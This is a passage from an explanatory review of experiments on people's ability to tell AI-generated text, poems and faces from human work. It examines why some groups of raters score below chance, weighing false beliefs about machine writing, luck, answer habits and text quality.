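### What raters thought GPT-3 could not do

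*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) gives a closer view of raters' beliefs. The researchers recruited 780 untrained raters through the online work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater judged five stories, five local news articles or five recipes. People wrote some of the texts, and either GPT-2 or GPT-3 wrote the rest. Raters who saw GPT-2's texts were right 57.9 percent of the time, and those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9 percent. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62 percent with GPT-2 to 48 percent with GPT-3, although 48 percent was not reliably different from chance.

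Raters in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although half of the texts were generated. Their explanations suggest that they underestimated the machine. One wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer". Another read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and judged it human because it contained a "personal description a machine wouldn't understand".

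Clark and colleagues labeled 150 of these explanations. Nearly half of the labels concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and a quarter concerned content. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so form was a poor guide to authorship. Raters also cited formality, clarity and errors as evidence both for a human author and for a machine. Agreement between raters was close to zero.

This lack of agreement is a problem for the idea that false beliefs push whole groups below chance, because a false belief must be widely shared to lower a group's accuracy. If one person takes errors as a sign of a machine and another takes them as a sign of a human, their mistakes cancel out in the average. Jakesch and colleagues found slightly more agreement, perhaps because each of their experiments used one narrow type of text, but both studies suggest that raters share their beliefs only weakly.

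If false beliefs are the problem, correcting them should help. Clark and colleagues gave another 1,170 raters one of three brief trainings before they judged GPT-3's texts:

| Training | What raters did beforehand | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read only the basic task | 50% |
| Instructions | Read that repetition and factual errors can help, while grammar, spelling and style can mislead | 52% |
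| Examples | Judged three practice texts, then saw the answers with explanations | 55% |
| Comparison | Picked the machine's text from three pairs, then saw the answers with explanations | 53% |

Only the training with examples gave a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The largest gain was for stories, from 48 to 57 percent, perhaps because raters saw from the examples that a machine could write something creative.

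The examples changed what raters looked for much more than they changed accuracy. In a sample of explanations from these raters, the share of labels about form fell from 47 to 33 percent, and the share about content doubled to 50 percent. Mentions of what machines can or cannot do fell from 28 to 18 percent. So a person can give up a false belief without finding a good cue to replace it. Three examples may also be too few to teach such a cue.

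### Better evidence from the Czech experiment

Some of the most direct evidence that beliefs matter comes from the Czech raters described earlier. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* compared the two texts in each pair on eight dimensions of style. Raters without feedback were right more often when the machine's text was more static than the human one (with more nouns and fewer verbs), was more formal and prepared, was more tightly connected, or covered more topics. The paper infers that these raters expected machines to write this way, which helped them only when the machine's text matched that expectation.

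Raters who learned the answer after each pair showed none of these four effects. Their better accuracy therefore seems to have come partly from dropping the stereotype. The improvement was much larger than in Clark and colleagues' experiment, but these raters saw 17 pairs with answers, while Clark's saw three examples.

Before the test, participants also rated how strongly they agreed that AI produces grammatically correct texts. Among those who received no feedback, each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale was associated with 26 percent higher odds of a correct answer. Among those who received feedback, the opinion made no difference. This would be expected if an accurate belief helps people until they can learn from feedback. However, the study tested nine opinions about AI, and only this one was clearly linked to accuracy in the group without feedback.

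### The same mistake with faces

Misleading cues led one group of people to score below chance when judging generated faces. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues showed 124 White American adults photographs of real White people and pictures from StyleGAN2, a later version of the face generator discussed above. Participants called 65.9 percent of the generated faces human but only 51.1 percent of the real ones, so their accuracy was about 43 percent. The researchers removed pictures with obvious flaws but did not otherwise select the generated faces for looking human.

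Miller and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid. Participants called 69.5 percent of the generated White faces human, but only 52.2 percent of the real ones. For faces of other races, they called 50.5 percent of the generated faces and 51.3 percent of the real ones human. About 69 percent of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, so the program may have learned to produce especially typical White faces.

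To see which cues people had misread, Miller and colleagues asked 610 others to rate the faces on 14 features without telling them that some were generated. This second group rated the generated faces as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. The first group had taken all three features as signs of a real person. They had read other cues correctly, including attractiveness and symmetry, but these had less influence (0.37 in standardized units, compared with −0.67 for the misleading cues).

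A program that used only the 14 ratings could tell real from generated faces with 94 percent accuracy. People could therefore see the relevant differences but drew the wrong conclusions from them. However, about half of the overall tendency to see generated faces as more human remained after the researchers controlled for all 14 features.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the same may happen with text, because language models also learn what is most common in their training material. But readers may find typical wording bland, and they may well take blandness as a sign of a machine.

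### Cues people use now

Jakesch et al. and Clark et al. tested people before ChatGPT made machine writing familiar. Many people now have firm ideas about how AI writes. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman et al. (2026) surveyed 74 high school and college students in Vermont, over 90 percent of whom were confident that they could recognize AI writing at least sometimes. The researchers also collected 11,882 notices that Wikipedia editors had placed on articles they suspected of containing AI-generated text.

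The students' cues often contradicted one another. Some described AI writing as flowery and complex, others as plain and simple. Some looked for errors and others for their absence. One student said AI writing has both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. The students agreed more about the long dash and about neutrality, describing AI text as unemotional and noncommittal.

Wikipedia editors tended to suspect the opposite, citing promotional language, enthusiasm and exaggerated claims of importance. Morgenstern and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that both groups suspect text that seems out of place. Students expect a person in a conversation to have feelings and opinions, while editors expect an encyclopedia article to be neutral.

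The study did not check whether these suspicions were correct, and contradictory cues can each be valid for a different kind of text. A language model may well sound too enthusiastic in an encyclopedia and too neutral in a chat. People can misjudge a text when they apply a cue from one setting to another, or when a person writes in a way they don't expect. Three editors placed about 70 percent of the Wikipedia notices, so the collection reflects their habits more than those of editors in general.

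Newer experiments that did check accuracy suggest that popular cues are of little use on their own. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 keen readers compare professional and AI translations of novels in excerpts of about 8,000 words. Readers picked out the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons. Ten judgments relied on common ideas about AI, such as that it uses many long dashes or avoids swearing, and five of them were correct. Readers who noticed overly literal translation were right in six of nine cases, compared with two of seven for those who cited voice or emotional tone. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that specific faults in the text are better evidence than general ideas about machines.

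In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (2026), Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues sorted 390 Japanese participants by how they explained their judgments of eight public comments on government proposals. Accuracy was 41 percent for those who relied on intuition, 43 percent for those who looked at phrasing and sentence endings, 44 percent for those who looked at how sentences connected, and 45 percent for those who considered overall structure and originality.

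These scores are not evidence of performance below chance. The answer scale had seven points, and the researchers counted the middle one, "neither", as wrong for every text, so someone who chose points at random would score three sevenths, or 43 percent. The differences between the groups are also small, and every participant judged the same seven generated comments and one human comment.

Two reports on the same survey give different figures for the share of participants who correctly called the human comment human. The earlier one, *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, gives 31.5 percent, while the later analysis by Zaitsu and colleagues gives 45.4 percent. The later analysis left out only 13 people, too few to explain the difference.

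*A moral Turing test* suggests that participants used some cues to improve their judgments. They had a weak ability to recognize moral arguments written by language models, and their success varied with the length of the text, typing errors and the use of the first person. But first-person pronouns did not indicate whether a person or a machine had written the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied, so the same belief about a cue can help in one test but not in another.

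### How this view differs from the quality argument

The quality argument requires the machine to write better than people, but false beliefs could push accuracy below 50 percent even when it writes worse. If raters believe that machines cannot write casually or clumsily, machine text written that way, even with deliberate mistakes, could pass as human more often than real human writing does.

In one of the selected job profiles in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the supposed author is a mother of three and grandmother of two who says, "I enjoy doing different things but I am a master at none," and describes herself as "very well at using my time". An ordinary generated profile from the same experiment lists degrees, an engineering license and 30 years of experience. The engineering profile would probably impress an employer more, but the grandmother's has the personal details that raters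 associated with people.

This is only an example, and Jakesch and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the profiles' quality. Readers may have found the selected profiles warmer and therefore better. If "quality" covers everything that makes a text seem human, the quality argument is compatible with any result, so it predicts nothing. A fair test needs people who do not know that machines wrote some of the texts to rate quality separately.

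Miller and colleagues collected ratings of this kind for faces, and the results support the false-belief explanation. Generated faces were more attractive than real ones, and people correctly took attractiveness as a sign that a face was generated, which improved their accuracy. They still scored below chance because they misread other cues, such as good proportions. But good proportions might also count as a kind of quality, so the results do not fully separate the two explanations.

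The literary translations fit the quality argument better. In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers thought the translation they preferred was the human one. In all 11 cases where readers preferred the AI translation, they believed a person had written it. In the two exceptions, readers preferred the human translation but thought AI had written it, one because of its long dashes and the other because its sentences seemed too French. Perhaps many readers first decided which version they liked and then looked for cues to justify their answer. If so, the cues people report don't reliably explain their mistakes.

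Mistakes can make machine text more or less convincing, depending on what raters believe at the time. In the profiles, grammatical problems made people slightly more suspicious, so adding errors would probably have made the machine text less convincing, while contractions and informal words would have made it more so. Some of the Vermont students now regard flawless grammar as a sign of AI, so a few errors might make a text more convincing to them. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), a study of fake product reviews, likewise describes misspellings and grammar mistakes as important for making a review feel authentic.

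People who use AI in everyday life often don't try to disguise it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined written answers to an online survey, some of which participants had produced with language models. Human raters were good at spotting these answers, judging by automatic checks that also flagged 80 percent of the participants the raters suspected. The study attributes this mostly to participants not trying to avoid detection, and warns that models can also write less polished and less detailed answers, which would be harder to recognize. Some conversation tests deliberately take this approach by having the model play a casual character, such as the shy young internet user mentioned earlier.

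## The sceptical view: luck, answer habits and unfair comparisons

A skeptic can argue that many below-chance scores come from bad luck on a short test, a habit of answering "human", or comparing the machine's text with careless human writing. Those scores would not need the quality argument or the theory of false beliefs to explain them.

### How many people luck puts below half

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) supported their footnote about impressive text by remarking that many participants had scored below 50 percent. They did not say how many, but their other figures are enough to work out how many would have scored that low by luck.

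They recruited 80 people for the quiz with GPT-3's articles and excluded nine who failed a check question, which leaves 71. Each person judged 25 articles, and 7.8 percent of the answers were "I don't know", so each person gave about 23 answers that counted. Suppose that all 71 were equally good and had a 52 percent chance of getting any one answer right. Someone then scores below half by getting 11 or fewer right. If C(23, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of 23, the probability of this is the sum, for k from 0 to 11, of

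C(23, k) × 0.52^k × 0.48^(23 − k),

which comes to 0.42. Luck alone therefore puts about 42 percent of the participants, or some 30 people, below half. It would also give about two of them a score of roughly 30 percent or less, although by assumption they are as good as everyone else.

The spread of the scores fits this picture. The 95 percent confidence interval for the group's average ran from 49 to 54 percent, or 2.5 points on either side of the middle. With 71 people, that is 1.99 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.254 points. Multiplying by √71 gives the standard deviation of the individual scores, about 10.6 points. If the participants differed only in luck, it would be

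√(0.52 × 0.48 / 23) = 0.104,

or 10.4 points. Large differences in ability would have spread the scores out more than this.

These figures still allow for the possibility that some people really did misread the articles. Brown and colleagues rounded the interval to whole percentages. If its true width was closer to six points than five, the individual scores had a standard deviation of up to 12.7 points. People's true accuracy could then have a standard deviation of about 7 points, with about four in ten people truly scoring below half. The second experiment, which used longer articles, had 62 participants after exclusions and only about 11 scored answers from each. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 17.7 points, compared with 15.3 expected from luck alone, but rounding could account for most of that difference.

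The low individual scores are therefore weak evidence for the argument in the footnote. One would expect them both if many readers assumed that impressive writing was human and if every reader was slightly better than a guesser.

### Stronger evidence about individuals

Longer tests reduce the effect of luck, but slowly. The table shows this for raters whose true accuracy is 52 percent.

| Answers per rater | Standard deviation of scores due to luck | Share of raters who score below half |
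|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10.4 points | 42% |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 33% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10% |

Even with 200 answers each, a quarter of these raters score below half. It is more useful to look for people who score further below half than guessing would explain. A researcher needs about 190 answers from someone whose true accuracy is 40 percent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting them, using a cut-off that only 2.5 percent of guessers would fall below. If the person's true accuracy is 45 percent, the researcher needs about 780 answers, which is more than most people would be willing to give.

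Testing the same people twice is another way to separate ability from luck. Let s be the standard deviation of people's true accuracy and e the standard deviation due to luck. If both follow normal distributions and the average is 52 percent, someone who scores x percent the first time will on average score

52 + r(x − 52), where r = s²/(s² + e²),

on a second test of the same length. If everyone is equally good, r is zero, and a person who scored 35 percent can expect 52 percent next time. If true accuracy varies by 7 points and luck adds 10.4, r is about 0.31, and the same person can expect about 47 percent. The GPT-3 experiment offers no such comparison, because Brown and colleagues let nobody take part more than once.

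Other experiments do show that people differ in ability. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024), 42 students in New Zealand each judged ten human and ten generated texts, and together were right 76 percent of the time. The researchers used a statistical model to separate differences in ability from luck. They estimated that a typical student had a true accuracy of about 78 percent, and that two thirds of students fell between 66 and 87 percent. Only about 2 percent of people would have a true accuracy below 50 percent, which is worse than chance.

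Chein and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also better at telling human from generated text. Luck on one test cannot predict the score on another, so luck does not explain all the differences in scores. The raters' average sensitivity was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.56. Sensitivity is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who reads the signs the wrong way. If it followed a normal distribution and all of the spread came from real differences between people, about 24 percent of people would be below zero. Some of the spread must be luck, so the true share is probably smaller.

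In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students play a game in which a person wrote the start of each text and a machine may have written the rest. The players had to find the first generated sentence. Average scores varied widely among those who finished more than 20 rounds. But the group as a whole did much better than chance, finding the exact sentence 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

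The Czech experiment is the most promising place to look for people who are reliably wrong. Raters without feedback were right 55.4 percent of the time. If they were all equally good, about a third would still get fewer than half of their 17 pairs right, but fewer than one in a hundred would get four or fewer right. In a group of roughly 127 people, several scores that low would be hard to explain by luck.

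### A habit of answering "human"

Answer bias can also put a person slightly below 50 percent. The GPT-3 quiz had 25 articles, so one version contained 12 human articles and 13 generated ones. Anyone who answered "human" every time would have scored 48 percent on that version and 52 percent on the other.

Researchers can remove this effect by calculating sensitivity, written d′. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people judged whether their online teammates were AI or human, uses the formula

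d′ = Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(F).

Here A is the share of AI teammates that a participant calls AI, F is the share of human teammates that the participant calls AI, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ introduced earlier. Shares of 0 or 100 percent would give infinite values, so the researchers add 0.5 to each count of "AI" answers and 1 to the number of teammates of that kind. For the reader who answered "human" to all 25 articles and scored 48 percent, d′ is −0.03, which is almost zero. In a paired test nobody can answer "human" to everything, so Zhao and colleagues instead measured whether judges favored the answer in the first or second position.

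The habit matters far more when a researcher reports results for one generated text, such as GPT-3's Methodist Church article, which only 12 percent of readers identified as machine-written. For the easiest of the 25 generated articles, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, the figure was 61 percent. Each quiz contained only about half of the generated articles, so about 33 people gave a scored answer on each one, and 12 percent is about four correct answers.

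To see whether bias alone could produce a result like that, suppose readers ignored the articles and answered "human" at a fixed rate. The next table gives the probability that at least one of 25 generated articles would get as few correct answers as the Methodist one (four or fewer out of 33), or as many as the Phoenix one (20 or more).

| How often readers answer "human" | At least one article at 12% or lower | At least one article at 61% or higher |
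|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.01% | 98% |
| Two thirds | 12% | 3% |
| Three quarters | 78% | 0.04% |

If readers had no bias towards answering "human", the Methodist article's result would be very unlikely. If they answered "human" two thirds of the time, as people did with GPT-3's texts in the later study by Clark and colleagues, it would occur in about one experiment in eight. A stronger bias would make it likely. But no single rate of answering "human" easily produces both extremes, so the articles must also have differed in how human they seemed.

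Readers had an obvious clue in the Phoenix article, which at one point repeats the sentence "You can change your mind" over and over. The Methodist article has no such fault. Its title also came from a real news story of early 2020, so readers who remembered the news may have trusted whatever followed. One could check this by looking at the answers of the other readers, who saw the same title above the human article. If nearly all of them also answered "human", the topic was convincing and GPT-3's prose may have mattered little.

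The same caution applies to averages over many generated texts. Lebrun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people correctly identified 40.45 percent of a machine's answers to research questions and 54.45 percent of human answers. So people said "human" to 59.55 percent of the machine's answers and 54.45 percent of the human ones, or 57 percent on average. Someone who said "human" 57 percent of the time without reading anything would get 43 percent of the machine's answers right. A bias towards answering "human" therefore accounts for 7 of the 9.55 points by which people fell short of 50 percent on the machine's answers. Only the other 2.55 points are evidence of misreading, because they come from people saying "human" more often to the machine's answers than to the human ones.

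### People mistaken for machines

Judges can mistake a person for a machine even when the person writes well. In Turing-test contests, the people who take part alongside the programs are called *confederates*. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes that researchers have called judges' tendency to mistake confederates for machines the "confederate effect" since 2005.

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a referee's account of the first contest for the Loebner Prize, a competition for conversational programs, in Boston in 1991. Ten judges exchanged messages with six programs and two people, each on a single topic. Judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer three times, at least once because a judge thought no human could know so much about the subject. Five judges took the winning program for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation",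 so its nonsensical replies seemed to fit the topic.

Some of these mistakes came from the rules. The organizers had told the judges that at least two of the participants were human. They had planned to use four people, but equipment failures left them with exactly two. A judge who mistook one of these two for a computer also had to mistake at least one computer for a human, unless he or she ignored the instructions, so one mistake could count twice.

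The contest shows that expertise can make a person seem less human, whereas the quality argument depends on the opposite assumption. By Shieber's count, the judges mistook programs for people eight times and Clay for a program three times. They were right in about 86 percent of their 80 decisions, so the contest is not an example of judges doing worse than chance.

### Careless, trimmed or contaminated human texts

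More often, skeptics complain that the human texts are poor. In the earlier model of quality scores, a minority of poor texts is enough to push raters below chance. Suppose a machine writes as well as most of the people in an experiment, but one human text in five is a standard deviation worse, perhaps because its author was in a hurry. Raters who take quality as a sign of a human author would then score about 46 percent. Dugan and colleagues took some of their texts from amateur stories on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, and they note that the writing there is not especially good, which makes it easier for a machine to match.

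But careless human writing can also help raters. The human texts in the study by Lebrun and colleagues were answers that people had typed into an online questionnaire about whether they would buy a used car from a robot. For each one, the researchers had ChatGPT answer the same question, and a second program reworded the result to hide its origin. The students first rated the quality of all 20 texts without knowing that a machine had written any. They rated the machine's text higher in three of the ten pairs, and the researchers noticed that the human texts in these pairs were informal, with obvious typing errors and unfinished sentences. In one pair they rated the human text higher because the machine's was full of jargon, and the other six showed no difference.

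When the students then judged who had written each text, they called the machine's text AI-written more often than the human one in every pair. Their opinion of a text's quality made no clear difference to whether they identified its author correctly. The preprint, *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests that they could tell the texts apart by style. Students took punctuation errors as a sign of a human author and difficult prose or a large vocabulary as signs of AI. The human texts were much easier to read, at about the level of a young teenager, while the machine's texts required a college reading level. The human texts were sometimes worse, but their flaws helped students recognise them as human.

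Researchers can remove such clues when they prepare the texts. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports that the Czech team removed formatting characters from both texts in each pair and made the quotation marks uniform. This treats both texts equally and stops people from winning by spotting something trivial, but it may change the balance between valid and misleading cues. For example, a rater might give equal weight to formatting, on which human texts lead by 0.4 standard deviations, and to smoothness, on which machine texts lead by 0.3. This rater scores 51 percent by the earlier formula for several cues. Without the formatting, only the misleading cue remains, and accuracy drops to 44 percent even though the rater's beliefs haven't changed.

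Some of the "human" texts may also be machine-written, since writers hired online can use a chatbot without the researcher noticing. Suppose a fraction f of the texts labelled human are generated, and raters call these human as often as they do the other generated texts. The gap between the two pass rates then shrinks from H − M to (1 − f)(H − M). Accuracy moves toward 50 percent but cannot cross it, so this contamination might hide a below-chance result but could not create one.

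### The writers who knew about a detector

How people write also depends on what they expect to happen to their text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available for help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyze their submissions, and nine did not. Most writers in both groups pasted the chatbot's text almost unchanged.

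Tabach then showed pairs of these pieces, one from each group, to 251 judges and asked which one a human had written. The judges did not know that both writers had access to the same chatbot. In 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's piece 54.13 percent of the time. If the guesses were independent, a difference this large would occur by luck only about once in 4,000 experiments. Yet the two groups' texts were similar on every feature Tabach measured, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and use of the first person.

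If someone had labelled the unwarned pieces "human" and the warned ones "machine", the judges' accuracy would have been 45.87 percent, which would look like a clear case of people doing worse than chance. Yet both sets would have come from the same kind of writer, and only what the writers had been told would differ. An experimenter who asks people to write "in their own words" could get different results from one who warns them about detectors, even if both test the same model.

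The effect is uncertain, however. The 1,999 answers concern only 41 texts by 21 people, and Tabach's test treats every answer as independent. A rough calculation from the published range of results for individual texts, counting each writer as one observation, gives a standard error of about 4.5 points for the 8-point gap between the groups, so the gap could well be chance. One warned writer also never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two pieces 72 and 76 percent of the time. Without those two pieces, the figure for the warned group falls to 52.1 percent. If they appeared about as often as the others, guessing would produce such a result about 7 percent of the time, even in a test that treats all answers as independent.

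Tabach argues that the judges noticed something that the measurements missed. That may be true of the writer who worked alone, whose pieces had many contractions and personal phrases, but the evidence is weak for the other writers.

### When ratings put GPT-3 above human writers

Some of the apparent evidence for below-chance detection comes from studies whose participants were never asked who wrote the text. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, gave 90 online workers five writing prompts each. Each prompt came with five stories, one by a person on Reddit and one by each of four versions of GPT-3. The workers rated each story from 1 to 5 without being told which one a person had written. On average, they rated the human stories 0.39 points lower than those by davinci, the largest GPT-3 model.

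Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call this result "likely incorrect" and blame the usual practice of averaging ratings. One problem is that a reader's true opinion of a story might be any number from 0 to 5, and rounding it up to a whole number can reverse which author scores higher. For example, suppose author A writes two stories worth 2.1 and 4.1, and author B writes two worth 2.9 and 3.9. B is better on average, by 3.4 to 3.1. But after rounding up, A's stories get 3 and 5, an average of 4, while B's get 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. Rounding up changes the gap between two authors by less than one point, so it can reverse a preference only when their true averages are closer than that.

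Readers also use the scale differently. If three readers prefer the human stories by one point each and a fourth prefers the machine's by four points, the average favors the machine even though most readers don't. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain that researchers can add up different people's ratings only if everyone's scale has the same end points. Researchers might be able to set those end points for translation by showing everyone a perfect example and a useless one, but they can't for stories, because there are too many ways to write a good one.

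Their alternative, *system-level probabilistic assessment*, compares the authors as a whole. After reading all the stories, each worker estimated the probability that one author was a better writer than another. The researchers averaged these estimates and checked whether the result differed from 50 percent. This method lets each reader decide whether one brilliant story makes up for four dull ones, and probabilities are easier to compare between people than ratings are.

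With this method the human writers came out slightly ahead of davinci, at 54.4 percent, which was not significantly different from an even chance. The method also ranked the four GPT-3 models in order of size, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had expected, and put the human writers above the smallest. It gave the expected answer in all five comparisons, while average ratings did so in only two.

This is good evidence that the ratings are unreliable, but it does not prove that the human stories were as good as davinci's. The researchers expected a tie because Clark and colleagues had found that people could not tell davinci's texts from human ones. But people can fail to identify an author and still prefer that author's stories, particularly if they don't think of good writing as a human trait. The difference in ratings was also weak, significant only at the 10 percent level after correcting for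 the number of comparisons.

Dugan and colleagues cite the study as reporting that people found GPT-3's texts significantly more human-like than human writing, "suggesting a detection accuracy of worse than random chance". Their summary leaves out the original researchers' doubts about the result. It also treats a judgment of how good the stories were as a judgment of who wrote them, which is the step the quality argument has to prove.

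### Why a whole group is harder to explain away

Some skeptics regard any accuracy below 50 percent as a sign of a faulty test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of Turing's test, a machine should never outperform humans, so its best possible pass rate is 50 percent. It cites a result in which people recognized GPT-4 as a machine only 46 percent of the time. That figure covers only conversations with the machine, so a bias toward answering "human" could explain it. Such a bias alone could not explain accuracy below 50 percent in a balanced test that counts both human and machine text.

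Luck also matters much less for a group than for one person. If 500 people each guess on 20 texts, the standard error of their average accuracy is half a percentage point. An average of 46 percent would be eight standard errors below chance.

The choice of texts is a more serious problem, because adding raters does nothing to solve it. Suppose texts from the same source vary in how often people call them human, with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 10 human and 10 generated texts, this variation alone gives the group's accuracy a standard error of

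½ × 12 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.7 points,

no matter how many people take part. An accuracy of 46 percent would then be unremarkable. With 100 texts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.85 points, and 46 percent would be very unlikely to come from an unlucky selection. So a large group that scores well below half on a balanced and varied set of texts has almost certainly taken real differences between the sources for the opposite of what they are.

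Poor human texts could explain why those differences exist, but not why people misread them. Raters who associate typing errors and clumsy sentences with human writers will do better when the human texts are full of them, as the New Zealand students did. Raters' accuracy falls below half only if they take these flaws as signs of a machine, and to explain that, the sceptic still needs the quality argument or a false belief among raters.

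## Whether whole groups score below half, and whether quality explains it

The poetry study mentioned earlier, published in 2024 by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh, is the best-known case of a large group scoring below half on written text. They chose ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary Dorothea Lasky, and took five fairly short and not very famous poems by each. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept its first five attempts, whatever their quality. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, each of the 1,634 participants read ten poems: five by one randomly assigned poet and five imitations of that poet. This gave 16,340 judgments, or about 163 for each of the 100 poems.

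Participants were right 46.6 percent of the time. Since half of the poems were generated, participants must have judged the imitations to be human 6.8 percentage points more often than the real poems. According to the publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*, the five poems that participants least often judged to be human were all by real poets. If the source of a poem made no difference, that would happen about 3 percent of the time.

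### How firm the poetry result is

Porter and Machery's significance test treats all 16,340 judgments as independent, which puts the result almost nine standard errors below 50 percent. But one person's ten answers can be correlated. In the most extreme case, every participant would have labeled either all ten poems correctly or all ten incorrectly. The standard error would then be √(0.466 × 0.534 / 1,634), or 1.2 percentage points. The result would still be 2.8 standard errors below chance, so an unlucky sample of participants is a poor explanation.

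An unlucky choice of poems is harder to rule out. If poems from the same source differ in how often people call them human, with a standard deviation of s points, the earlier formula for the choice of texts gives a standard error of 0.1s with 50 poems of each kind. A score of 46.6 percent would then be within the normal range of luck only if s were more than about 17 points, which is possible in a collection that includes both Middle English verse and Allen Ginsberg. The 100 poems also fall into ten groups, one for each poet, so they are not independent examples. Readers very likely do misjudge these particular poems, but it is somewhat less certain that they would misjudge another hundred.

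*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), a computer scientist's reply to the study, points out that for one of the imitations, ChatGPT had copied lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Even if every reader had called that poem human, leaving it out would raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

### What the readers liked

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems from the same collection on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, originality, wit and overall quality. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had written them, and told a third nothing about their origin. The group told that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had actually written them. The third group preferred the AI poems.

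Porter and Machery conclude that this preference contributed to the mistakes in the first experiment. On their account, readers expect to like human poetry more than AI poetry, but they find the imitations easier to understand, enjoy them more, and take that enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote them. This is the quality argument applied to casual readers of poetry.

The two experiments used different people, so they don't show directly that readers who liked a poem also misjudged it. The reanalysis by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, covers people who both rated poems and judged whether a human wrote them. They more often called a poem human if they had rated it highly. Based on the reanalysis's estimate of that effect, readers would have to rate the machine's poems about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale for liking to produce the whole gap of 6.8 percentage points.

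The effect of the labels strengthens the earlier doubt about whether liking a poem influences what readers believe about its author, or the other way around. Even readers in the third group, who saw no label, might have rated a confusing poem lower because they suspected a machine wrote it.

*Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a similar pattern for short stories. Readers often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written them. They also struggled to tell the two kinds apart, which is a weaker result than reliably mistaking one for the other.

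Porter and Machery also offer a second explanation for the poetry result. When participants explained their answers, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. They may have believed that machines produce nonsense, and so mistook difficult poems for a program's failures. This explanation doesn't require readers to prefer the machine's poems. A reader could find a rhyme about autumn leaves dull and still call it human because it is coherent.

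In this collection, the poems that are easy to follow are also the ones casual readers like, so both explanations predict the same errors.

### A rule that sorts the poems

Davis shows that AI poetry is not "indistinguishable" from human poetry in Porter and Machery's own sample, despite their paper's title. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme in consecutive pairs (AABB) or on alternate lines (ABAB). Leaving out the copied Chaucer, the rule correctly classifies 87.8 percent of ChatGPT's poems and 88 percent of the human ones. Five of the six human poems it misclassifies are Shakespeare's sonnets.

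Davis wrote the rule after looking at the poems, so it might fit them better than it would fit new ones. He also tried it on an anthology of 702 human poems, and it correctly classified 85 percent of them as human. This is a good test of how often the rule mistakes human poems for machine ones, but it does not show how well the rule catches new machine poems.

Readers could therefore see a large difference between the two sources. The rule's pass rates differ by about 76 percentage points, while the readers' differed by 6.8 points in the wrong direction. A small share of backwards answers would be enough to produce the observed score. Suppose readers applied the rule backwards in a fraction f of their answers, treating regular rhymed stanzas as a sign of a human poet, and guessed in the rest. Accuracy would then be about 0.50 − 0.38f, which equals 46.6 percent when f is 9 percent. If some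 readers used the rule correctly, the backwards answers would have to outnumber theirs by 9 percent of all answers.

Nobody has shown that readers did this, but one could check by comparing the results for each poet. ChatGPT's imitations of Shakespeare are sonnets, and so are the Shakespeare poems that Porter and Machery chose, so form doesn't help readers tell them apart. If a mistaken belief about form caused the errors, readers should have scored closer to 50 percent on the Shakespeare poems than on the Walt Whitman poems, where ChatGPT's imitations rhyme.

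### Better for whom?

Davis also denies that ChatGPT's poems are any good. He finds almost no original thoughts, metaphors or phrases in the 50 poems, and he notes their simple vocabulary, lack of literary allusions and some nearly meaningless lines. Apart from the sonnets, he sees almost no resemblance to the styles ChatGPT was supposed to imitate. He considers Whitman's poem incomparably better than the imitation printed next to it, and comes close to calling this an objective truth.

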